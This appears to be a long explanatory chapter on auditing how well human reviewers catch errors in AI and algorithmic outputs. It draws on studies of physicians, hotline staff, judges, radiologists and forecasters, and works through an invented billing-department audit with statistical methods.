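To calculate H, the auditor also needs to know how many corrections repaired real errors, which requires a second sample. In both processes, reviewers repair errors in 4% of all outputs. They miss errors in 1% of outputs in the first process and 16% in the second, so H is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, for the first and 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, for the second.

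This method is better at exposing a bad process than at measuring how good a process is. If the expert finds two errors in 200 unchanged outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.3% to 3.6%. Even if the auditor knew the 4% exactly, H could be between 54% and 94%.

Finding no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) considers a worker who checks AI drafts. It takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, but a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking therefore saves time unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

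The sample should include outputs that no reviewer saw. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents software that picks out the AI responses an editor is most likely to change, while limiting the share that the editor merely confirms. The correction rate then depends partly on the software's settings. If 500 of 10,000 responses are wrong and the software sends an editor 500 responses, including 200 of the wrong ones, a perfect editor would correct 40% of them, but 300 errors would remain among the responses nobody reviewed. Mirrokni and colleagues could count these missed errors because they had the right answer for every test response. In normal use, a company wouldn't know about them.

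Experts miss errors too, and an expert who finds only half of the errors in the sample will make the review process look much better than it is. The expert therefore needs more time than the original reviewer had, and ideally the source material as well.

### Planting errors in the queue

The other way to estimate H is to plant known errors, as QE4PE did with translations, and count how many the reviewers fix. If they fix 45 of 60 planted errors, the estimate of H is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The auditor knows where the planted errors are and can easily remove the other 15 before anyone uses the outputs.

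The estimate of missed errors varies widely across the interval for H. With a correction rate of 5.9% and an F of 2%, missed errors would make up about 0.8% of all outputs if H were 84%, but three times as many, or 2.4%, if H were 63%. Halving the width of the interval requires roughly four times as many planted errors. The calculation also treats the 60 results as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if they come from only a few reviewers who differ widely in skill.

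Planted errors alone reward reviewers for being suspicious, since anyone who rewrites every output will probably catch most of them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, recommends including statements that are surprising but true and counting how often people change them. It combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

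d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors and changes 2% of correct outputs scores 2.7. One who catches 90% but changes 25% of correct outputs scores 2.0. The second reviewer catches more errors but is worse at telling errors from correct outputs. An organisation might still prefer the second reviewer if missed errors do much more harm than unnecessary changes.

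Estimating F also requires a large sample when errors are rare, because most outputs are then correct and a small mistake in F has a large effect. If F in the first process were 3% rather than 2%, the same correction rate would imply that 3.8% of outputs contain errors, not 5%. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Allowing for the test's mistakes lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating the test's false-positive rate on only 32 uninfected people.

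### Planted errors must be realistic and rare

Airports have long used planted errors. Their X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags, and screeners who miss too many may have to retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way, such as a knife passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse.

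Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. If they caught all the unrealistic ones, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Nobody knows whether they did, but the example shows how a few obvious fakes can inflate the catch rate. Planted errors in text can be just as conspicuous if the auditor writes in a different style from the AI.

The mix of errors matters too, as it did when people checked emissions figures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the basic automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. An auditor should therefore measure H for each type of error and weight the results by how often the system actually makes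 that type.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people caught a smaller share of targets that appeared in 2% of images than of targets that appeared in 50%, and also raised fewer false alarms. This complicates the correction-rate equation, because H and F can both change when p does.

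Planting errors can change the catch rate it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. About half of the students also had 50 extra trials mixed in, all with a T, which raised the overall share to 25%. After each extra trial, the researchers showed them where the T was. The others did a block of 50 extra trials, half of which had a T. Both groups caught more of the Ts in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra trials. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that it largely disappeared if the planted targets didn't resemble the real ones.

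An organisation that wants alert reviewers might welcome this effect. But if it plants errors for only one month, the result will probably overstate how well people review during the rest of the year. Adding 60 errors to 1,000 outputs that already contain 50 would more than double the error rate. Spreading them over 6,000 outputs would raise the rate only from 5% to 5.9%, but the test would take longer.

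Timing may also matter. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but an auditor should avoid planting errors right after an obvious failure, when people may be more alert than usual.

### Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages

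Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

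The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, so H was about one-third. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one fixed all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of these physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits, so 55% to 65% changed something. At most 35% fixed the error, so at least a fifth edited the draft and left the error in it. An auditor who counted every logged edit to a faulty draft as a catch would have greatly overestimated H, so the auditor has to check whether the edit removed the error.

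Four errors and 20 physicians from one region are too few to give a precise catch rate for doctors in general. The catch rate could also be lower or higher in practice than in the simulation. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, and doctors might catch a smaller share if errors were rarer. But they might also read more carefully when a real child is ill.

A high correction rate would be weak evidence that clinicians catch errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI drafts they received and needed to edit nearly all of those they did use. When clinicians edit almost every correct draft for tone or length, the correction rate barely depends on how many errors they catch. If 10% of drafts contain errors and clinicians edit 90% of the correct ones, the correction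 rate is 81% if they catch none of the errors and 91% if they catch all of them.

### A scoring glitch at a child-welfare hotline

Sometimes a malfunction causes the errors. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm. It marks the cases with the highest risk that a child will be removed from home as mandatory investigations, which staff need a supervisor's approval to decline.

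For more than a year, a glitch fed some wrong data into the tool. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all cases marked as mandatory, but 43% of those marked by mistake. The 34% includes the mistakes, so the gap between wrongly and correctly marked cases must be wider than nine percentage points.

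The contrast was sharper when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Overestimated scores showed a clear pattern only in the highest range.

An auditor could learn very little from an overall override rate of 34%. Staff might override 34% of good and bad scores alike because they can't tell them apart, or because they strongly dislike computers. Comparing the override rates for bad and good scores is more informative because indiscriminate overriding raises both and leaves no gap between them. In the equation, that gap estimates H − F, while the overall rate mixes H and F in unknown proportions.

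Other overall rates at the hotline were just as uninformative. Among the cases that a correctly working tool would have marked as mandatory, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. The share of all cases investigated stayed at about 45%, which on its own might suggest that staff ignored the tool.

The 43% is not quite a catch rate, because a wrong score doesn't necessarily make the recommended action wrong. A caller may describe something alarming about a family with a low-risk record, and staff were supposed to take that into account. Some evidence suggests that they chose well. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and only 15% of the others. Nobody could make the same check on the calls that staff declined.

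De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They say people hired later might be less able to spot the tool's mistakes.

### When the correction rate falls

A falling correction rate can mean that the system is improving or that the review is getting worse. The table starts from the first process and changes one thing at a time.

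| | Correction rate | Planted errors caught | Missed errors, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.9% | 80% | 1% |
| The system makes half as many errors | 4.0% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors | 3.9% | 40% | 3% |

Fatigue and growing trust can both lower H. An auditor may be able to tell them apart by timing, because fatigue should worsen during a shift and improve after a rest, while trust should build over a run of good outputs. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

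In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The typical size of the pull requests hardly changed, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

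Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, mainly because people who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the code would have kept inspecting it just as closely. But reviewers comment mostly when they find something to discuss, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All four main AI agents received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

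Activity was also a poor guide to inspection in the programming experiment. Typing and cursor speed didn't distinguish people who fixed a hidden defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes versus 5.8) and a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Even a falling catch rate on planted errors isn't always a sign of neglect, because it makes sense to check less when errors are rarer. Under Lijo's formulas, with the same costs as before, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain errors, and for five minutes if the error rate falls to 2.4%. If the system stays the same but the worker comes to believe that only 1% of drafts contain errors, the worker will check for less than a minute.

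| | Drafts corrected | Errors caught | Drafts with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of drafts wrong, and the worker knows it | 9.2% | 92% | 0.85% |
| The system improves to 2.4%, and the worker knows it | 1.5% | 64% | 0.85% |
| Still 10%, but the worker believes it is 1% | 1.5% | 15% | 8.5% |

A worker's correction rate falls by the same amount whether the worker is adjusting to a better system or trusting the system too much. Review time and the catch rate also fall in both cases. But the worker who adjusts to a better system misses no more errors than before, while the one who trusts it too much misses ten times as many. Lijo tested the effect of false confidence only on an AI reviewer. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

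*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and periodically testing how many errors they can catch without the system's help. If reviewers do well unaided but poorly in the normal queue, they probably still have the skill but need more time or need to pay closer attention. If they do poorly in both, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

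## Testing whether the overseer knows something the system does not

A reviewer who catches most of a system's errors may still be easy to replace. Suppose a planner raises every December forecast because the software underestimates Christmas sales. The corrections help, but the company could get the same benefit by adding the Christmas effect to the software. The car parts buyers who heard from suppliers which parts were failing would be harder to replace, because their company's tool had no record of those conversations.

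An overseer's corrections can keep improving results only if they fix a flaw in how the system uses its information or add information the system lacks. Any other improvement is due to chance. A company can usually build the fix into the system, but someone has to keep supplying the missing information.

### Swapping decisions between matched cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for whether a human expert has information the system lacks. Suppose a doctor sees many pairs of patients with identical records, and in each pair admits one patient and sends the other home. If the admitted patient is usually the one who needed hospital care, the doctor must know something that isn't in the records.

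The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the person's decision reveals nothing about the outcome beyond what the recorded inputs already reveal. In symbols,

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's decision or prediction, and X is the set of inputs available to the system. The statement reads "Y is independent of Ŷ, given X". The test has five steps:

1. Pair cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
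2. Count the errors in the real decisions, or use another measure of loss.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.
5. Find how often the swapped decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, settling ties at random.

The share in the last step is approximately the p-value, the chance that someone with no extra information would do this well. Swapping doesn't change the total number of admissions, so a doctor can't pass just by admitting more people.

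In the invented example below, the doctor admitted one patient from each pair. Admitting a patient who didn't need care or discharging one who did is an error.

| Pair | Admitted patient | Discharged patient | Errors | Errors if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needed care | Did not | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Needed care | Did not | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Needed care | Did not | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Did not | Needed care | 2 | 0 |
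| 5 | Did not | Did not | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made three errors. Swapping the fifth pair changes nothing, so only the other four matter. Random swaps would produce fewer than three errors 1 time in 16 and exactly three errors 4 times in 16. Counting half of the ties gives a p-value of 3/16 (about 19%), which is weak evidence. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.07%.

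Exact matches are rare when a system uses many inputs or precise measurements. Suppose one patient in each pair has slightly lower blood pressure. That patient might be a little more likely to need care, and doctors might be a little more likely to admit them. The real decisions could then beat the swapped ones even if the doctors used only the recorded data.

Alur and colleagues prove that imperfect matches can raise the chance of a false alarm by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where L is the number of pairs and ε is the most that any pair departs from an even chance of its two decisions falling either way round. If ε is 0.01, using 100 pairs could raise the chance of a false alarm by up to 63 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless. More pairs make the test more sensitive, but the auditor often has to accept worse matches to get them.

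An auditor can also match cases on the system's prediction instead of its inputs. A reviewer who passes this version of the test adds something to the prediction, but perhaps only by using the same data better. If the reviewer passes when predictions are matched but fails when inputs are matched, the corrections probably repair a flaw in the system, provided the test had enough pairs to detect extra information.

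### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. It doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days. The table compares the doctors with two simple rules.

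| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Patients needing care who were admitted | Patients not needing care who were sent home | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The doctors passed the test easily. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only 2 (p < 0.001). An auditor who compared only accuracy might miss this and replace the doctors with a rule.

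This is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but it doesn't mean they had much. Swapping made no difference in the other 956 pairs. In the 44 where it mattered, random swapping would have produced about 44 errors, and the doctors made 4. Their extra information therefore prevented about 40 errors among 2,000 patients.

The result may also overstate what the doctors knew. The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but admission makes an urgent procedure more likely. If specialists treated some patients who would have recovered at home, those admissions would look correct whatever the emergency doctors knew. Alur and colleagues argue that this is much less of a problem at these hospitals because specialists usually made the treatment decisions and the records showed which discharged patients came back.

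### Reading the same X-ray differently

People sometimes improve on a system without extra facts. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah looked for cases that no model in a group could tell apart. They compared how well three radiologists and eight models detected atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the models were about equally accurate.

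All eight models reported atelectasis in 148 of the X-rays. The radiologists cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who didn't have it, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who did.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the images differently. A better model could learn to do the same. Until then, the hospital has good reason to send radiologists the cases where all the models agree that the lung has collapsed. Some of the advantage may not be real, though, because the reference answers came from a vote of five other radiologists, who may read X-rays with the same habits as the radiologists being tested.

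### Knowledge that changes no decision

Extra information can improve a prediction without improving any decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure this gap with a quantity they call boundary regret. It is the expected reward lost by keeping the system's original action after hearing from the person:

boundary regret = reward from the best action − reward from the original action

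Both rewards are expected values, calculated after combining the person's information with the system's prediction. The main theorem is that the value of consulting the person equals the average boundary regret over all the responses the person might give. If no possible response would make a different action better, the consultation has no value for that decision, however much it improves the prediction. The proof relies on the possible updated probabilities averaging out to the original one. Keeping the original action therefore has the same expected reward with or without the consultation, so any gain must come from switching actions.

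Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist's reading is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 30%. If each correct decision is worth one point, the hospital should treat anyone whose chance of disease is above 50%. A reading that lowers the chance to 30% would change the decision to no treatment, raising the expected reward from 0.3 to 0.7. This happens half the time, so the consultation is worth 0.2 points on average.

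Now suppose treating a sick patient is worth five points, because missing the disease is so dangerous. The hospital should treat anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of disease. It would treat this patient whether the chance was 30%, 60% or 90%, so the same reading can't change the decision and is worth nothing.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays that five radiologists had checked for five conditions. When all correct decisions had equal value, the readings that improved predictions most also tended to have more decision value, with an average correlation of 0.48. When the rewards justified treatment only if the probability of the condition was above five-sixths, 18 of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs had no estimated decision value.

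The measure can also help a hospital choose which cases to review. With equal rewards and enough time to review 10% of cases, choosing those with the highest expected boundary regret gained 0.088 points per case, averaged over all cases. Choosing those where the radiologist was likely to add the most information gained 0.046. Choosing the cases nearest the treatment threshold gained 0.074, and this rule was almost as good as boundary regret when missing a disease was penalized five times as heavily as a false alarm. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit without predicting what each radiologist will say.

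The rewards in this study were invented, and a hospital that misjudged its own rewards would review the wrong cases. A reading with no value today could also become useful if the hospital gained a new treatment option. Boundary regret is therefore a good guide to which cases to review, but low boundary regret is weak evidence that a radiologist knows nothing the model doesn't.

### Real knowledge and oversized corrections

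Boundary regret assumes that someone combines the person's information with the system's prediction correctly, but people who make their own corrections may combine them badly. Suppose software forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products with identical histories. A planner keeps the first forecast and raises the second to 160. The first product then sells 100 units and the second sells 120.

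The planner's forecasts miss by 40 units in total, while the software's miss by only 20. Swapping the planner's forecasts would raise their total miss to 80, so the planner evidently picked the right product to raise. A planner who did this consistently would pass the pair-and-swap test while making the forecasts worse, because swapping changes which product gets each oversized figure but doesn't make the figures smaller.

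The correction slope is one-third here, so adding only a third of the planner's correction would have made both forecasts exactly right. Real planners may add less useful information, since Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked.

### Judges who override a risk score

Some American judges see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

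The researchers measured how many of each judge's released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again. They compared this with an estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with the same share of defendants released. Keeping the release rate equal prevents a lenient judge from looking unskilled just for releasing more people.

An estimated 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, 90% did worse, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. An auditor would have struggled to find the better judges from a correction log, because those judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records.

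The difference seems to come from how the judges used information the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness or a threat to a victim described in pretrial officers' reports. Angelova and colleagues trained models to predict the decisions of the better and weaker judges from the algorithm's inputs alone. The two groups' predicted decisions would have led to nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' were worse.

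This comparison is partly circular. The researchers had already sorted the judges by how their released defendants behaved, so even judges who had just been lucky would tend to beat their predicted decisions. But luck can't explain the whole result, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise.

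Both groups of judges had extra information, but the weaker judges seem to have used it badly. They were less likely than the better judges to release defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release defendants whose reports noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

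The weaker judges also overreacted to news about other people. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate didn't fall.

*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes an earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained to copy judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. Such a model keeps the judges' usual habits but loses their day-to-day inconsistency and any information missing from the data. In that study, the judges' inconsistency apparently did more harm than their extra information did good.

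### What detained defendants would have done

Nobody learns how detained defendants would have behaved if the judge had released them, just as a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it declined would have repaid their loans. An auditor can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that isn't in the data.

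*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that when judges act on unrecorded information, the data may give only a range for how their decisions compare with an algorithm's. The paper gets an exact answer by assuming that, among people with the same recorded data, release is unrelated to how they would behave. But this assumption rules out the possibility an auditor wants to test, which is that judges use unrecorded information that helps predict behavior.

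The court assigned cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how all the defendants would have behaved if released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated the calculation for groups below different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed.

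The estimated misconduct rate for all defendants was 14.7%, compared with 15.9% for those the judges released. If the estimate is right, the judges tended to detain people who were slightly safer than those they released, which would explain how so many of them did worse than chance. The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. Without the random assignment, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. When they relied less on extrapolation, they still estimated that at least 87% did.

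A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, favoured judges over a risk tool that recommended either cash bail or release on a promise to return to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where they hadn't seen it and about 25% of those where they had. Seeing it did not significantly improve their decisions.

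The trial included no cases in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had, given the missing outcomes. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool's recommendations had a higher error rate than the judges' decisions, even under the assumptions most favourable to the tool.

The trial doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Angelova and colleagues. The tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while judges who hadn't seen its recommendation imposed it in only a quarter. In many of its errors, the tool recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A tool that recommends cash bail at too low a risk score can make many such errors even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as a judge does. The Wisconsin judges may therefore have done better because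 they were more lenient, not because they knew more about each defendant. If so, the county could get some of the same benefit by raising the risk score at which the tool recommends cash bail.

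## How to audit an oversight process with its correction log

An auditor can combine the methods described so far into one procedure. The order matters because nobody can do the first two steps reliably once the results are known.

1. Save every baseline output before anyone can change it, along with the version of the system that produced it and the rule for deciding which outputs people review.
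2. Write down the quality measure and what reviewers should achieve.
3. Take a random sample of corrected outputs and score both versions, without telling the scorers which is which.
4. Split the results by the size and direction of the correction, by reviewer, and by how reliable the system usually is on that kind of case.
5. Have an expert check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers left unchanged, and of any that skipped review.
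6. Plant known errors and count how many the reviewers fix.
7. Test any pattern on later data before acting on it.

The first step includes the selection rule because oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, a point *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes about public services.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of medical AI systems that work through cases in stages, is a good example of how to score corrections. It records whether a correction removed the original error and, separately, whether a new and potentially unsafe problem appeared at either of the next two stages. A single score for each correction could hide the new problems.

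*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends creating each planted error by making one known change to an independently verified answer. It also recommends running the test with and without an explicit instruction to look for errors. If reviewers do much better with the instruction, they can find the errors but don't normally look hard enough.

### An invented billing department

Suppose an energy company uses AI to draft replies to customers' questions about their bills. All the figures in this example are invented. In March, the AI writes 10,000 drafts. The company divides them at random among five reviewers, who together change 3,000.

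Before scoring anything, the auditor and the managers agree that the review is meant to remove serious errors. They define a serious error as a false statement, a wrong amount or the omission of something the customer needs to know. Reviewers may also improve the tone, but this doesn't count towards their score.

The auditor calls a correction large if it changes more than a tenth of the words. The auditor also notes whether it makes the reply longer or shorter. This gives four groups, and experts check 150 corrections from each against the customers' accounts.

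| Correction | Number made | Errors removed in the 150 checked | Errors introduced in the 150 checked | Estimated net errors removed by the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, longer | 900 | 25 | 1 | 144 |
| Small, shorter | 900 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Large, longer | 600 | 40 | 5 | 140 |
| Large, shorter | 600 | 15 | 20 | −20 |

The corrections removed an estimated 400 serious errors and introduced 136, a net reduction of 264. Here, the direction of a correction is a better guide to whether it helped than its size. Additions helped whether large or small, but cuts did no good overall because reviewers sometimes deleted a deadline or a fee.

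The auditor then splits the same results by topic. In earlier checks, about 3% of drafts on routine questions contained a serious error, compared with 25% of drafts on disputed bills. Corrections to drafts on disputed bills removed an estimated 300 errors and introduced 40. Corrections to drafts on routine questions removed an estimated 100 and introduced 96, so nearly all of the net reduction in errors came from disputed bills. The auditor groups drafts by their topic's past error rate rather than by their individual scores, because a draft with no error can only get worse on this measure.

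Next, the experts check 350 unchanged replies and find serious errors in 14. This 4% rate suggests that about 280 of the 7,000 unchanged replies contain a serious error (95% confidence interval 170 to 460). The experts also estimate that 60 serious errors remained in drafts that reviewers changed in some other way. The AI therefore made about 740 serious errors, and reviewers caught 400 of them, or 54%. Customers received 476 serious errors, including 136 that reviewers introduced.

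The auditor also adds 100 drafts with planted errors to the queue. Reviewers fix 45 of the 50 wrong amounts but only 20 of the 50 omissions, for an overall catch rate of 65%. About 70% of the AI's real errors are omissions, so weighting the results to match lowers the rate to 55%, close to the 54% from the samples. If the two figures had been far apart, the planted errors might have been unrealistic or the experts might have missed many real ones.

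The evidence that large cuts do harm is still weak. The cuts introduced 20 errors and removed 15, and a split at least that bad would occur about one time in four if cuts were equally likely to do either. In April, the auditor checks 400 more large cuts and finds that they introduced 62 errors and removed 36. A split at least that bad would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the company can reasonably act on the finding.

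### Turning findings into rules

The company could require a reason for large cuts, but it should limit this to the kinds of cuts that have done harm before or could be very costly if wrong, because having to give a reason can also discourage necessary corrections.

A prompt to take a second look is less of a burden. When a reviewer shortens a reply, the software could list the dates and amounts the reviewer deleted and request confirmation. For forecasts, *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) describes a sequence of prompts that could use a classifier like Baker's. The software displays an explanation of its forecast, then prompts the planner to reconsider whether to change it and by how much. The planner enters a reason code, and the software later reports which kinds of correction helped. Van Hove works for a software vendor, Aera Technology, and gives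 no figures for how much the prompts improve accuracy. A company could measure any improvement by showing the prompts for a random half of the corrections.

A minimum size for corrections can work for forecasts, but it would be a mistake in the billing department, where small additions removed about 150 serious errors. The company could save more time by reviewing only a sample of the routine replies, since reviewing all of them removed an estimated four more errors than it introduced. It should not stop reviewing them entirely, because that estimate is rough and a routine reply can still contain a very costly error.

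Van Hove likewise advises planners not to adjust forecasts for products that have little effect on the business or are easy to forecast. The food company Kraft Heinz tracks the share of forecasts that nobody adjusts.

### Shrinking corrections by formula

A company can also let planners change forecasts freely and then use a formula to remove the planners' usual bias. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) develops such a method with data from two distributors of consumer goods. The method uses the size and direction of a correction to predict how far the planner's final forecast will be from actual sales.

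Some products sell in much larger quantities than others, so the researchers divide each correction by the software's average miss for that product. They do the same with the error that remains after the correction. They then fit a curve to past data to estimate the average remaining error for corrections of each relative size. The debiased forecast is

final forecast + m × f(d/m)

where d is the correction, m is the software's average miss for the product, and f is the remaining error that the curve predicts.

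Suppose software forecasts sales of 100 units for a product and usually misses by 20. A planner raises the forecast to 160, so the correction is three times the usual miss. If past corrections of that relative size left forecasts too high by 1.5 times the usual miss, f is −1.5. The formula subtracts 30 units (1.5 × 20) from the planner's 160 and gives a forecast of 130.

The researchers tried two kinds of curve, one from a smoothing technique that assumes little about the curve's shape and the other a power function fitted separately to increases and cuts. They found the predicted error could approach the size of the correction but not exceed it, so the formula can cancel an extreme correction but shouldn't reverse it.

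The paper fits the curves to about 80% of one company's data and tests them on the rest. The table converts the paper's logarithmic measure to the AvgRelMAE scale.

| Measure | Software | Planners | Planners, after power function | Planners, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error, without the largest 2% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| Median percentage error | 17.9% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 14.4% |
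| AvgRelMAE | 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On the relative measure, the planners cut the software's average miss by 7%. Debiasing more than doubled that reduction, to about 16%, although the formula had no information about the market beyond the planners' corrections. The researchers don't report whether the test data came from later months, which would have been a harder test.

Davydenko and colleagues also note that a straight line fitted to these data would come close to the "50% model, 50% manager" rule that Blattberg and Hoch proposed in 1990, which means using about half of each correction. Such a fit implies a correction slope of about one half, the break-even point for squared error, so these planners apparently had real information but lost most of its benefit by overcorrecting.

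Halving every correction isn't a safe rule for other companies. In the study of four companies, the manufacturers' cuts were already close to the right size on average, so halving them would have lost much of their benefit. But debiasing seems to work more widely. Fildes and colleagues found it effective when they reanalysed data from six studies. Van Hove cites research by Brau and colleagues in which having a machine correct people's biases afterwards worked better than ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field.

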